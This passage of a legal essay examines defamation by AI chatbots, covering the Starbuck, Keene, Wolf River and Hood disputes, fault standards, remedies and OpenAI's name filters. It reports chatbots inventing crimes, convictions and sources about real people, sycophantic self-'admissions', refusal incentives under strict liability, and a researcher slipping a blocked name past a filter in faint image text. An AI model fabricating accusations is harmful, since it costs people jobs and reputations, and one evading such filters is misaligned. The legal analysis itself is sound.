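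English law has the reverse problem. Its defence of honest opinion requires that an honest person could have held the opinion based on a fact that existed at the time. This requirement works well for machines, since an opinion based on an invented conviction would fail it. But under section 3 of the Defamation Act 2013, the claimant can defeat the defence by showing that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and nobody at the developer holds an opinion about the nurse. Read literally, the defence might never protect an opinion generated by a chatbot, even one that follows fairly from true facts. The statute has a separate rule for publishing somebody else's opinion, but that rule assumes a human author whose belief a court can examine.

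### Truth and faithfulness to sources

The truth defence applies to AI-generated factual claims without any change, because it depends on whether the claim is true, not on whether anyone intended, believed or researched it. The claimant in the Frankfurt case lost because the overview was not false, and the publishers in the Munich case won on the alleged link to the scam because they produced evidence against it. It remains unsettled who should lose when there is no evidence. For a claim without any source, the English and German rule that the defendant must prove truth is better.

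Truth gives the developer a complete defence. Faithfulness, which means that an answer matches the documents it relies on, does so only in exceptions such as reports of court proceedings. The two are often confused, but an answer can have either without the other. If the local website is wrong about the nurse, a faithful summary of it is false. If a page mentions only a person's job and the model adds a real conviction from its training data, the answer is true but unfaithful to the page.

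Faithfulness is much easier to check. To find out whether the nurse stole drugs, somebody may have to interview witnesses. To find out whether a page accuses her of it, software only has to read the page. A developer could build such a check in three steps:

1. Separate the answer into individual claims and pick out those that accuse someone of wrongdoing.
2. Find the passage that is supposed to support each accusation.
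3. Test whether the passage supports it, and whether the passage is about the same person.

The last step has to include checking that the source is about the same person. Each sentence in the answer about Jeffery Battle could have matched some web page about a man with almost the same name, so checking the sentences one at a time might have passed them all. Comparing careers or ages would have exposed the error. In the Munich case, a simpler check would have been enough, because the law firm's article did not mention the publishers.

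OpenAI's expert in *Walters* testified that a developer cannot feasibly monitor the accuracy of answers as a model generates them. Even if that is right, checking whether an answer matches pages the system has already retrieved is a smaller task than checking whether the answer is true. The comparison adds cost and delay and will sometimes go wrong. It cannot detect a lie on the original page, and it cannot be used on a claim that came only from training. But a developer that finds no passage to support an accusation can leave the accusation out without establishing whether it is true.

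## What can stand in for intent: knowledge, negligence and reasonable publication

A developer that cannot prove an accusation true may still escape liability if it was honest or careful. These defences assume that someone formed a belief about the accusation, such as a reporter who trusted a source or a ward manager who confused two nurses. When a model falsely states that someone was convicted of a crime, nobody at the developer has read the statement or formed a belief about it.

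The result then depends on who has to prove what the publisher believed. A developer that never read the statement will win if the claimant must prove that the developer knew it was false, but will lose if the developer must prove that it held a reasonable belief. International and English law contain a rule of each kind.

### Opposite results from the same missing belief

The United Nations Human Rights Committee asks states to consider excusing errors made "without malice", at least those about public figures. *Error but without malice* (Carter, 2016) treats this as a principle that states may not impose liability for such errors about public officials. A fabricated claim is always an error, and a model cannot wish anyone harm. If the model's lack of malice were enough, the principle would excuse every fabricated claim about a politician, including one the politician had already disproved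 to the developer.

Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises AI companies, lists in *Can AI Defame* the possible defence that hallucinations are "not the result of human choice or agency" and so cannot meet the American requirement of actual malice. This is true when the software picks the words. But people at the company decide what to do after a complaint, and the Committee was concerned about critics who make honest mistakes, not companies that leave a known mistake in place.

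The public interest defence in section 4 of the *Defamation Act 2013* requires the defendant to have reasonably believed that publishing "the statement complained of" was in the public interest. An editor who ran a bribery story can testify to that belief, but nobody at the developer whose chatbot summarised the story can. The journalism exemption in data protection law raises the same problem. The developer could say it believes that answering questions about politics is generally in the public interest. That probably isn't enough, since a newspaper cannot defend a false story by saying it believes that journalism is generally in the public interest.

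*Defamation Bill FINAL Tracked Changes* (2013), a marked-up copy of the bill, shows the original wording, "acted responsibly in publishing". That wording would have suited software better, because a company can act responsibly without any employee holding a belief about a particular sentence.

Courts and legislators therefore need a substitute for belief. They could assess what the company knew after a complaint or how carefully it designed and tested the model, or they could impose liability without fault.

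### Starbuck's complaints to Google

Robby Starbuck, who had already settled a similar suit against Meta, relies mainly on what Google knew. According to Adams's opinion, which assumes Starbuck's allegations are true, as the rules require at that stage, he first complained in December 2023, after Bard, the chatbot Google later merged into Gemini, had linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck sent two more letters, on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and Google's legal department received both.

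His claim concerns 22 outputs that Google's AI tools generated between August 14 and October 17, 2025, after the two letters. It does not cover what Bard generated in 2023. Nine of the outputs accuse him of sexual assault, abuse or harassment, or report such accusations. Four place him at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Others describe an invented ex-wife, restraining order and assault conviction, and the last describes him shooting a man in the leg and pleading guilty to reckless endangerment. Google does not contend that any of this is true.

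The parties agreed for the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. He argued that Google knew its tools were inventing crimes and let them continue. Google replied that he had not disclosed what the letters contained, and the judge did not know which false statements they identified, if any. She still let the claim proceed because the letters might have covered all 22 statements, and the responsible employees might have read them and done nothing.

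The dates help him more with the last output than with the first five. The first five came only two days after the second letter, and a company might reasonably need longer than that to find and fix a fault. The last came eleven weeks after the first letter, so if Google had taken no action by then, it could hardly plead lack of time.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so American courts look at what its staff knew. Adams quotes the rule from *Sullivan* that the state of mind must be "brought home" to the people in the organisation responsible for the publication. The *New York Times* had articles in its files that contradicted the advertisement, but the Supreme Court held that this did not prove that the employees who accepted the advertisement knew it was false.

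A language model's training data may include an accurate report that the nurse was the whistleblower, and a search tool may have retrieved that report seconds before the model generated the false claim. Under this rule, both copies are like the articles in the newspaper's files, because the company had the report but no responsible person had it in mind.

A complaint can help establish knowledge only if it reaches the right people. Google objected that Starbuck had written to its lawyers and not to the engineers who control the output. Adams would not assume that the lawyers had no responsibility for the output, since managing such tools is "certainly a team effort" and there is almost no case law on the point. After the parties have exchanged evidence, Starbuck will have to show who read the letters and what those people could have done.

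If courts required an injured person to find the responsible engineer, a company could protect itself by sending every complaint to a department with no power to act. The nurse, who does not know how the developer organises its staff, could never give effective notice. *Harte-Hanks* partly answers this problem, because the Supreme Court treated a newspaper's deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. A complaints system that keeps information from everyone who could use it looks much like that kind of avoidance.

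Some other evidence of malice, such as invented sources, is less applicable to software. Adams notes that courts have inferred malice from invented sources, and Starbuck alleges that Google's tools cited sources that do not exist. A reporter who invents a source is being dishonest, but a model can invent one without anyone at the company knowing. The invention is good evidence that the product is faulty, but it proves knowledge only if the company had learned about it and done nothing.

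### The chatbot's supposed admissions

Starbuck also relies on answers that Google's AI generated about itself, which he presents as admissions. According to those answers, it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" designed to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike.

Google pointed out that the plaintiff treats the AI as a fabricator everywhere else in his complaint. Adams thought this argument premature. She thought it at least possible that the system tracks its users and counted them correctly, and that it can examine its own design. She called the theory of deliberate engineering "sensational", but would not disregard it before either side had produced evidence.

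In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), Volokh calls a model's claims about the facts or the law "red herrings". He doesn't think they are admissions by the company, or even evidence. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) also puts the judge's word "sensational" in quotation marks when introducing this way of proving malice.

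Volokh's doubt is well founded. A model has no access to records of other people's conversations unless somebody connects it to them, and it cannot recall why its designers made their choices. If a user asks how many people received false information, the model is likely to produce a precise seven-figure number whether or not anyone has counted. The question may also suggest the answer, because models tend to agree with an accusation that the user presses. Google's logs would be much better evidence of how many people saw the outputs, and internal messages would be better evidence of what its employees intended.

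The supposed admissions matter to the ruling because the judge relied on the number of users, 2.8 million, to infer that somebody other than Starbuck had received the 22 outputs. If that number is itself fabricated, Starbuck will need to point to actual readers. The complaint names neither of the two people who approached him, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that they may be hard to identify.

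### What the Delaware court left undecided

The ruling of July 24, 2026 only allows the lawsuit to continue. Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams accepted the assumption "without casting any position on the viability of Starbuck's claims". The motion disputed publication, actual malice and damages but did not raise Section 230, so the ruling does not address whether Section 230 applies.

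The complaint also had to meet only a very low standard. In Delaware a complaint survives if success is reasonably conceivable, which the judge describes as closer to possibility than to probability. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), a summary of an interview with Volokh, calls the state's pleading rules "unusually permissive". At trial, Starbuck must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than most civil claimants carry. A court could easily find his evidence insufficient then, even after accepting the same allegations at this stage.

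The part of the case most likely to last is Starbuck's claim that Google went on publishing the statements after its executives and lawyers knew about them. Volokh applies his argument from notice to this claim in The Volokh Conspiracy.

### Keene's life sentence

A federal case in Illinois gives more detail about what happened after each complaint. James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs and was sentenced to ten years. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence in prison for the FBI against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. According to the ruling of September 14, 2026, quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Google's AI Overviews stated in 2025 that Keene was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page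 that contained none of this.

The most likely explanation is that the system attributed to Keene the record of the man he had informed on, much as the chatbot attributed a colleague's conviction to the nurse.

Judge Thomas Durkin let Keene sue over the three overviews about a life sentence, but not over a fourth, which said he had been convicted of drug trafficking. He had pleaded guilty to something close to that. Google argued that readers could have found the mistake by following the link to Wikipedia. The judge replied that a reader with no reason to doubt the overview often wouldn't look further. Pew research reported by Malwarebytes supports him, finding that the share of users who click on an ordinary search result falls from about 15% to about 8% when an AI Overview appears.

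Keene alleges that he complained on May 27 and 31, 2025, and again after June 27, and that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. These apologies could be valuable evidence because apologising for an error suggests that someone at the company had understood the complaint and accepted it. Starbuck, by contrast, still has to establish what his letters to Google contained.

On October 14, 2026, Keene filed an amended complaint. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports its new allegations:

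- On June 15, 2026, an overview again had him serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina, which repeats a claim from 2025.
- On July 8, an overview called him a "successful drug/gun dealer".
- On September 27, he was a "former drug-dealing kingpin".
- On September 28, he had received ten years for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy".

Keene says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge. As a limited public figure, he must prove actual malice. As evidence, he points to Google's failure to correct the errors over seventeen months. These allegations are unproven, and Google had not answered them by mid-October.

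Google could reply that it tried to fix the problem and failed. An attempt would be some evidence against recklessness, particularly if Google had retested the search afterwards. It would be weaker evidence if Google had only blocked one search phrase and waited for the next complaint.

### When the accusation returns in different words

A model rarely repeats itself exactly, so a rule based on notice is of little use if it covers only the sentence in the complaint. Suppose the nurse writes to the developer that its chatbot falsely reported a conviction for stealing drugs, and encloses an official certificate that she has no convictions. Over the next year the chatbot gives other employers these answers:

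1. She has a criminal record for taking controlled medicines.
2. She spent six months in prison for theft.
3. The hospital dismissed her over missing drugs.
4. She once assaulted a patient.

The developer knows enough to recognise the first two answers as false, because nobody without a conviction has a criminal record or a prison sentence. It cannot tell from the certificate whether the hospital dismissed her. If she had also explained that she reported the theft, it would have good reason to doubt the third. Nothing in her letter concerns the fourth.

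In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a national court to order the removal of posts "equivalent" to one it had already found defamatory. The message had to be essentially the same, and Facebook could not be required to make its own fresh assessment of each post. The case was about court orders, not fault, but it supports applying the same limit to knowledge. A developer should answer for a reworded claim that it could recognise as false from what it already knows.

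By this standard, Keene's case is strongest on the claim that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, which reappeared almost unchanged. The claims about guns are new, so he would have to show that his earlier complaints had exposed the confusion behind them. In Starbuck's case, the riot claim appeared four times in two weeks, and each repetition would count against Google if the letters mentioned it. The invented shooting appeared once, in October, and the August letters are unlikely to have mentioned it.

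An injured person should therefore complain about the underlying fact as well as the AI-generated sentence. A complaint that states "I have never had a criminal conviction" covers far more future answers than a screenshot of one answer does. A complaint that explains the cause, for instance that the system has confused two people, covers even more.

Notice also has to amount to more than a denial. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth of the statement. The nurse's certificate would create such doubts, but a minister's angry letter denying bribery would not, because people who did take bribes also deny it.

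### Carelessness before anyone has complained

The nurse's main difficulty is that she had no chance to complain before she lost the job. Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* made a similar point about Mark Walters, that nobody at OpenAI knew about the particular statements unless he had told the company. A rule based only on notice would protect every developer from liability for the first accusation against each person, and one accusation may be enough to keep an applicant from getting a job.

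Negligence covers that first answer. It is the usual American standard for private claimants, including in California, according to Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*. The court would look at decisions people made before the model answered, such as whether to test it on questions about criminal records.

The American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) provides a formula for negligence. A defendant is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that one answer in 100,000 about private people's criminal records costs someone a job worth $20,000 (all the numbers here are invented). The expected loss is 20 cents per answer. If a one-cent source check would halve the errors, it would prevent ten cents of that loss, so omitting it is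 negligent. Having a person then review every answer would cost two dollars each and prevent at most the remaining ten cents, so a developer could reasonably decide against it.

The nurse would also have to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the answer about her. If a check would have halved the errors, there is only an even chance that it would have stopped this one, and civil courts require more than that. She may therefore lose if she has only general statistics, even when the developer was plainly careless.

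An expert could produce better evidence by putting the manager's question to the same version of the model a thousand times without the check and a thousand times with it. If the false conviction appeared in 300 of the first thousand answers and in 10 of the second, the check would probably have saved her job. This test works only if the developer has kept the old model and its settings. A court could reasonably draw conclusions against a developer that deleted them after receiving her complaint.

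All this assumes that carelessness about people in general is enough, which American courts have not settled.

### How often models are wrong about people

A court judging a developer's care would want to know how often comparable systems make the same mistake, but the available figures mostly measure other things. Malwarebytes cites a *New York Times* analysis that found AI Overviews accurate about nine times in ten, and notes that Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. The analysis covered questions in general, so it does not show how often answers about people are false. Most false answers about people, such as a wrong birthplace, also do not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

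In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI reported that the model had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly known facts concerning people, against 16% for the older o1. Both models are long out of date, and their scores don't show how the systems of late 2026 perform. The comparison is still useful because o3 also gave more correct answers, 59% against 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more correct claims and more false ones. A developer that considered only the number of correct answers might prefer o3, although o1 would have invented fewer facts about people.

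A court could learn little about the nurse's case from even a current PersonQA score, because the benchmark uses people with well-documented lives. The useful figure would be the number of false accusations per thousand questions about people with little or no public record, with separate counts for neutral and loaded questions and the rate at which the model declined to answer. A developer that publishes its average accuracy but has never measured false accusations against such people has not tested the risk she faces.

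### Liability without fault

Strict liability would avoid these problems of proof. If the nurse showed that the chatbot made a false and damaging statement about her to the manager, the developer would have to pay for her loss.

There are good arguments for strict liability. The developer profits from the answers and can spread the cost of errors across millions of users, whereas the nurse bears the whole loss of her salary. The developer is also the only one who can make the model safer, and under strict liability it gains from every reduction in errors, even reductions that no court would have thought to require. English libel law, which does not require proof of intention, is already close to strict liability. Since section 4 fits chatbots so badly, an English court might apply something like strict liability to them by default.

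In the United States, *Gertz* rules out strict liability for defamation, and the judge in *Walters* rejected a negligence theory partly because it would have amounted to strict liability. If Salib is right that model output is not protected speech, the constitutional obstacle disappears, but a state would still have to decide whether strict liability is wise.

The main argument against strict liability is that developers may stop giving useful answers. In the example above, the source check costs one cent and leaves an expected loss of ten cents per answer. If the developer earns two cents per answer, it makes a profit of one cent under negligence. Under strict liability it loses nine cents, so it will refuse the question, even if a correct answer is worth a dollar to the user. This is because strict liability makes the developer pay for all the harm its answers do, while it receives only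 a small part of their benefit. Under Article 19, a state that caused refusals on this scale would struggle to show that it had chosen the least restrictive rule.

The objection is weakest for the question asked in the nurse's case, because an employer loses little if the chatbot only points to the proper records office. Strict liability would therefore be much easier to defend if it covered only unsourced accusations of crime against private people, rather than everything a model generates about anyone.

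| Rule | The first clinic, before she complains | A second clinic, after she complains with proof |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge after notice | She recovers nothing | She can recover if responsible staff knew and did not take reasonable steps |
| Negligence | She can recover if a reasonable precaution would probably have prevented the answer | She can recover more easily, since ignoring proof is itself careless |
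| Strict liability | She recovers her loss | She recovers her loss |

The knowledge and negligence rules work well together. Liability for negligence gives the developer a reason to test before release, and knowledge justifies a harsher response, such as punitive damages, when the developer ignores proof that a claim is false. A politician in the United States can use only the knowledge rule, and so depends entirely on complaining early and in detail.

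### Reasonable publication as a test of process

Reasonable publication, unlike negligence, leaves the burden of proof on the publisher. It could still work for AI if courts examined the developer's process instead of its belief. The official commentary on the *Defamation Act 2013* gives this approach some support because it describes section 4 as based on *Reynolds*, which was mostly about conduct. But courts would find it hard to interpret section 4 in a way that ignores the words "reasonably believed", so Parliament would probably have to restore something like "acted responsibly".

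For a chatbot that searches the web, checking each accusation against its source could stand in for the verification that Lord Nicholls expected of a newspaper. Keene's overviews would have failed such a check, because the Wikipedia page mentioned no life sentence for him. The check also has to compare the strength of the chatbot's claim with that of the source's. Reason describes related lawsuits, reported in June 2026, which allege that AI summaries overstated the accusations in real documents. In one, the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused Sergii Grybniak of breaking both antifraud and registration rules, and had won summary judgment on registration. A summary that reported the fraud accusation as a finding would be false even if it cited a genuine document about the right man.

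A developer can test a model for false accusations before release, a step with no equivalent in Lord Nicholls's list because a newspaper cannot run trials to see what mistakes it will make. The developer could recruit volunteers with little public record, including whistleblowers, witnesses and people who share a name with a criminal, and ask the model about them repeatedly in neutral and loaded terms. If the true rate of false accusations is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. A developer that finds no false accusations in 3,000 answers can be fairly confident only that the rate is below one in a thousand. If users ask 100,000 such questions a day, that result is consistent with up to about a hundred false accusations daily.

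A responsible reporter holds back a weak story, and a model can do the same by declining to answer. How readily it declines depends partly on how the developer scores its answers during training and testing. Suppose a correct accusation earns one point, a false one loses *c* points, and declining earns nothing. If the accusation has a probability *q* of being true, answering has an expected score of *q* − *c*(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, guessing is always worthwhile. With a penalty of 99 points, the model should accuse someone only when the probability is above 99%. This method requires reliable probability estimates from the model, which the developer would have to test separately. Refusals must also be uniform, because if a chatbot reports that most job applicants have no known convictions but declines to discuss one of them,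 an employer will conclude that this applicant has a conviction.

The test should also cover how the developer responds to complaints, although *Reynolds* mostly concerned what a newspaper did before it published. A chatbot can repeat the statement to a new reader every day, and each answer after a complaint is a fresh publication. A responsible developer would accept complaints from people without an account, pass them to someone who can change the output, and then test the model with varied questions about the person. If Keene's allegations are true, Google apologised promptly but still failed this part of the test.

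A test like this would keep two purposes of the original defence. Careful publishers could still make mistakes on matters of public interest without being held liable, and people would be safer because careless publishers would lose the defence. In the bribery example, a developer that had matched its summary to the newspaper's report, identified the newspaper as the source and responded properly to the minister's evidence would have a defence even if the newspaper was wrong.

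The defence should remain limited to matters of public interest. A chatbot's private answer to an employer does little for the public, so careful engineering alone is a poor reason to make the nurse bear the loss.

One of Lord Nicholls's factors, whether the publisher sought comment from the claimant, is much harder for a chatbot to reproduce. A newspaper can telephone the nurse before it prints the story, and she can explain that the court convicted her colleague. A chatbot that answers in seconds cannot wait for her reply. The closest substitute would be a service that lets people see what the model generates about them and submit corrections with evidence before an employer asks the chatbot about them. This would help only people who think to use it, and the nurse had no reason to suspect that she needed it.

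## Civil remedies, corrections and filters: what is proportionate

A claimant who has proved falsity and fault still has to ask for a remedy. The nurse would want her lost salary and would want the chatbot to give the next employer a different answer. Any order that grants these remedies also affects what the chatbot can tell other people, so it must meet the necessity requirement of the Article 19 test.

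### Why defamation belongs in the civil courts

Criminal defamation law gives governments a way to punish critics and does little for the person defamed, who usually needs money or a correction. The UN Human Rights Committee leans towards its abolition. The British Parliament abolished criminal libel in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2009, and people there still sue for libel in the civil courts.

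This safeguard carries over easily to fabricated claims, because crimes usually require intent and civil liability often does not. According to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a guide for people whom AI has falsely accused of crimes, criminal defamation in Taiwan requires an intention to spread the statement to the public. The criminal code punishes negligence only where a provision says so. The civil code also covers negligence, and lets the injured person claim compensation and ask for measures that restore their reputation. Someone falsely accused by AI in Taiwan could therefore sue even if nobody meant to accuse them, although a prosecutor could not charge anyone with defamation in that case.

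A state could solve the prosecutor's problem by making careless defamation a crime for AI developers. It would then punish an engineer who had never heard of the nurse for a kind of mistake that it does not punish in a person who gossips carelessly.

Criminal law has a practical advantage because a complaint to the police costs nothing. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely described as a convicted criminal, told The Courier that suing OpenAI would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, more than he could afford. But a state can make civil justice cheaper, for example through a small-claims tribunal or a regulator like those that hear complaints under the GDPR.

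Abolishing criminal defamation is not enough if the civil rules stay very strict. South Korea has both criminal and civil liability for defamation, and even a true statement can be a crime there unless it serves the public interest. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) ranked the country fourth of six jurisdictions for protecting speech in generative AI. They concluded that the strict application of its defamation laws had curtailed online speech, including AI-generated content.

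### Whether large fines would silence lawful answers

A large enough fine could make a developer as cautious as a journalist who fears prosecution, even though a company cannot go to prison. Under the GDPR, a fine can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. For example, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion might answer 100 million questions a year about people's criminal records and earn two cents from each, or $2 million in total (apart from the 4%, the numbers in this example are invented). The maximum fine is $2 billion, so a 1% chance of it each year costs the developer $20 million on average, ten times what the answers earn. Its cheapest option is to refuse all 100 million questions, although it would have answered most of them correctly.

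The fine has this effect because it is based on the whole business, while the income at stake comes from a small part of it. The effect would largely disappear if the regulator could fine only conduct that the developer can avoid without refusing questions, such as leaving a proven falsehood in place for a month after a complaint. The conduct that triggers a fine therefore matters more than the maximum amount.

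Damages can be excessive too. In *Tolstoy Miloslavsky v United Kingdom* (1995), an English jury had awarded £1.5 million against the author of a pamphlet that accused a peer of war crimes. The European Court of Human Rights held that the award violated Article 10 because it was so large and English law then gave judges too little power to control such awards. The court accepted the injunction against repeating the accusation.

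Prison would still deter more lawful speech than a fine of any likely size. A developer's shareholders pay the fine, but they also profit from the answers. An employee who could go to prison over an answer gains almost nothing from it, so they have a strong reason to block anything doubtful.

Evidence on how developers respond to different degrees of pressure is limited. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues put 512 lawful but controversial prompts to eight leading models and found that outright refusals had become rare, except from a model made by Alibaba, which operates under China's strict state controls. This only weakly supports the idea that severe sanctions produce refusals, because the prompts were about political and social controversies rather than whether a named person had committed a crime, and Chinese controls go far beyond fines for defamation.

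### What damages can repair

The nurse may never learn why the clinic rejected her. The Minnesota solar installer Wolf River Electric was in a better position, because its customers told it. In September 2024 its staff discovered that Google's AI Overviews falsely described the company as facing a lawsuit from the state's attorney general. Its complaint, Wolf River Electric's *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), lists business that it says it lost within nine days in March 2025:

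- On March 3, a customer who had looked the company up on Google cancelled a contract worth $39,680.
- On March 4, another person turned down a proposal for $26,400.
- On March 5, a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract, although the chief executive had explained that the claims were false.
- On March 11, a non-profit organisation withdrew from two projects worth about $174,000 together.

These add up to about $390,000 in contract prices, not profits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a letter in which the company put its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. In June 2025 it estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. To justify such figures, it would have to show that many other customers stayed away for the same reason without saying so.

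Compensation for proven losses is easy to defend as proportionate, even when the sum is large, because it matches the harm. Presumed damages are more likely to deter lawful answers. American law already limits them, as Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) explains. If the subject is of public concern, even a private claimant may have to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages, so most claimants will be limited to the losses they can prove.

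Wolf River's case has moved slowly. Google tried to move it to federal court, but on January 9, 2026, a federal judge returned it to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a thirty-day deadline. The ruling did not address whether the overviews were defamatory. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of real losses.

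報新聞 covers five disputes over false AI claims: those of Wolf River, Hood and Mark Walters, and Robby Starbuck's separate suits against Meta and Google. By November 15, 2026, no court had awarded damages in any of them.

### What Starbuck got from Meta

Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the Capitol riot and that Meta had failed to correct this after he complained. Lambert (2025) notes in *Defamation in the AI Age* that the parties settled four months later. They did not disclose the terms, but according to 報新聞 they announced that Starbuck would advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations in its AI.

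Work on hallucinations could help other people whom the chatbot might falsely accuse. Advice on political bias, however, has no obvious connection to the invented riot claim. A court could not have ordered Meta to take that advice, because the order would have affected lawful political answers as well as the false statement. A company may choose its own advisers, but a legal threat that leads it to change lawful answers does more than protect one person's reputation. The settlement also offers little to someone like the nurse, because no company would want their advice on political bias.

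### Correcting an answer that nobody printed

A newspaper that wrongly reported the nurse's conviction can print a correction in the same place, where many of the same readers will see it, and add a note to the online article. Under section 12 of the Defamation Act 2013, an English court can order a losing defendant to publish a summary of the judgment. These measures work because the newspaper published one fixed text.

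A chatbot composes its answer again each time someone asks, so there is no fixed text to correct. Wolf River's complaint records what happened when people searched for the company in slightly different words, most of which Google's autocomplete had suggested:

| Search phrase after the company's name | What the AI Overview stated |
|---|---|
| "lawsuit" | The company is currently facing a lawsuit from the attorney general |
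| "lawsuit" (another version) | The attorney general sued it in 2022 along with other solar companies |
| "lawsuit Minnesota settlement" | The attorney general sued it as a lender and recovered over $300,000 from solar companies for consumers |
| "lawsuit update today" | The attorney general sued it in April 2022, and the case continues |
| "company legit lawsuit" | The attorney general has sued it, and authorities are investigating its practices |
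| "sued by attorney general" | The attorney general sued it in March 2024 as one of several lenders |

Wolf River does not lend money, and the attorney general has never sued it. If Google had corrected only the version that mentioned a 2022 lawsuit, people who used the last phrase would still have read about a 2024 lawsuit.

A developer can come closer to a real correction by storing the correct fact instead of a corrected sentence. When a question contains the nurse's name, software could add a short note to the material the model receives: "This person reported a theft. The court convicted a colleague." The model would then have the right information however the user words the question. This takes much less work than changing the model, but the model may fail to use the note or may apply it to another nurse with the same name. The theft may also come up in answers to people who only wanted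 to know where she trained, so it would be better to add the note only when a question or a draft answer touches on crime.

Unlike a newspaper, a developer that keeps records of conversations can also find the accounts that received the false answer and send them a correction. A message to the clinic manager would help the nurse more than any public notice. But targeted corrections would require the developer to store and search private conversations, and they would fail where the user had deleted the conversation or had used another company's product built on the same model. A court could limit the intrusion by ordering a search for one name over a few months.

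Corrections arrive too late once people have started repeating the claim. In February 2025, a Reddit user wrote that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and a week later someone who had just interviewed for a job there saw "major red flags". A search tool might later retrieve such a post and cite it as a source. The overviews also suggested that dissatisfied customers contact the attorney general. Wolf River says that several did, and such complaints could help bring about a real investigation.

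### Ordering a developer not to repeat a claim

An injunction forbids the defendant to repeat a particular claim. American courts traditionally refused to grant injunctions against libel, because an order to keep silent resembles censorship. Some have become more willing, and in *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007) the California Supreme Court allowed an order against repeating statements that a court had found defamatory at trial. Under such an order, the defendant has to stop making a claim only after a judge has examined it. An interim order, such as the one against Google in Munich, comes earlier and on less evidence, so a court should grant one only in a clear case.

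The order has to describe the forbidden claim at the right level of detail. "Do not state that the attorney general has sued Wolf River" covers all six versions of the claim and nothing else. Adding "in 2022" would make the order too narrow, since it would leave out the version dated 2024. "Do not make false statements about Wolf River" would be too broad, because Google could not tell from it what to prevent.

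Even an order with that wording would suppress accurate news if the attorney general sued the company in five years' time. The court should therefore limit the order to claims about lawsuits that do not exist, or let Google apply to end it when the facts change. The same applies to an order about the nurse, who could in theory commit a crime later.

An injunction is also harder for a developer to obey than for an editor, because a developer can make a claim unlikely to reappear but can't guarantee that it won't. Under a strict order, a developer could face penalties for contempt of court if the claim reappeared once in a million answers, despite its best efforts. To avoid that risk, the developer might refuse every question about the claimant. An order to take specified steps, test the result with varied questions and report back to the court would protect the claimant almost as well.

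### Blocking a name

The simplest way to obey any such order is to stop the chatbot from mentioning the person at all. OpenAI appears to have first done this in Brian Hood's case.

In 2005 Hood, then chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it. ChatGPT gave correct names, dates and places from the scandal but falsely added that Hood had been found guilty and spent 30 months in jail. In 2023 his lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice threatening a defamation suit.

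Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI ended the dispute in April 2023, before Hood's 28-day deadline, by agreeing to block the false claims. But Hood told The Courier that OpenAI ignored the first letter, then replied aggressively and relied on its disclaimer. He took the story to the press while his lawyers were writing to OpenAI. OpenAI changed the newer version of ChatGPT to describe his role correctly and made the older version return an error message when asked about him.

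Hood never sued, mainly because of the cost, but also because the changes had reduced the damages he could expect. Wilding adds in *Test case tanks* that Hood would have struggled to prove that enough people had read the claim to justify a large award, and that the publicity had already repaired some of the harm. A developer can thus make a lawsuit uneconomic by fixing an error late, and the injured person is left with the legal bills and months of worry.

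In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever a conversation contained certain names, including Brian Hood and the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Ars Technica traced this to a fixed filter that stopped the answer before it reached the user. ChatGPT had earlier invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, but he had not sued, and OpenAI had never contacted him about it. Mark Walters, who had sued, was not on the list. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats.

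A name block stops almost every false claim about a person in the product that uses it, however the claim is worded, but it also stops true statements and harmless uses of the name. With Hood's name blocked, ChatGPT could no longer tell a student that he had exposed the bribery at Note Printing Australia, for which he deserved credit. ChatGPT also blocked the name "David Mayer", which OpenAI attributed to a mistake by one of its tools. Ars Technica pointed out that hundreds or thousands of people may share that name, and that a teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. One researcher ended a ChatGPT session by hiding the name in faint type inside an image.

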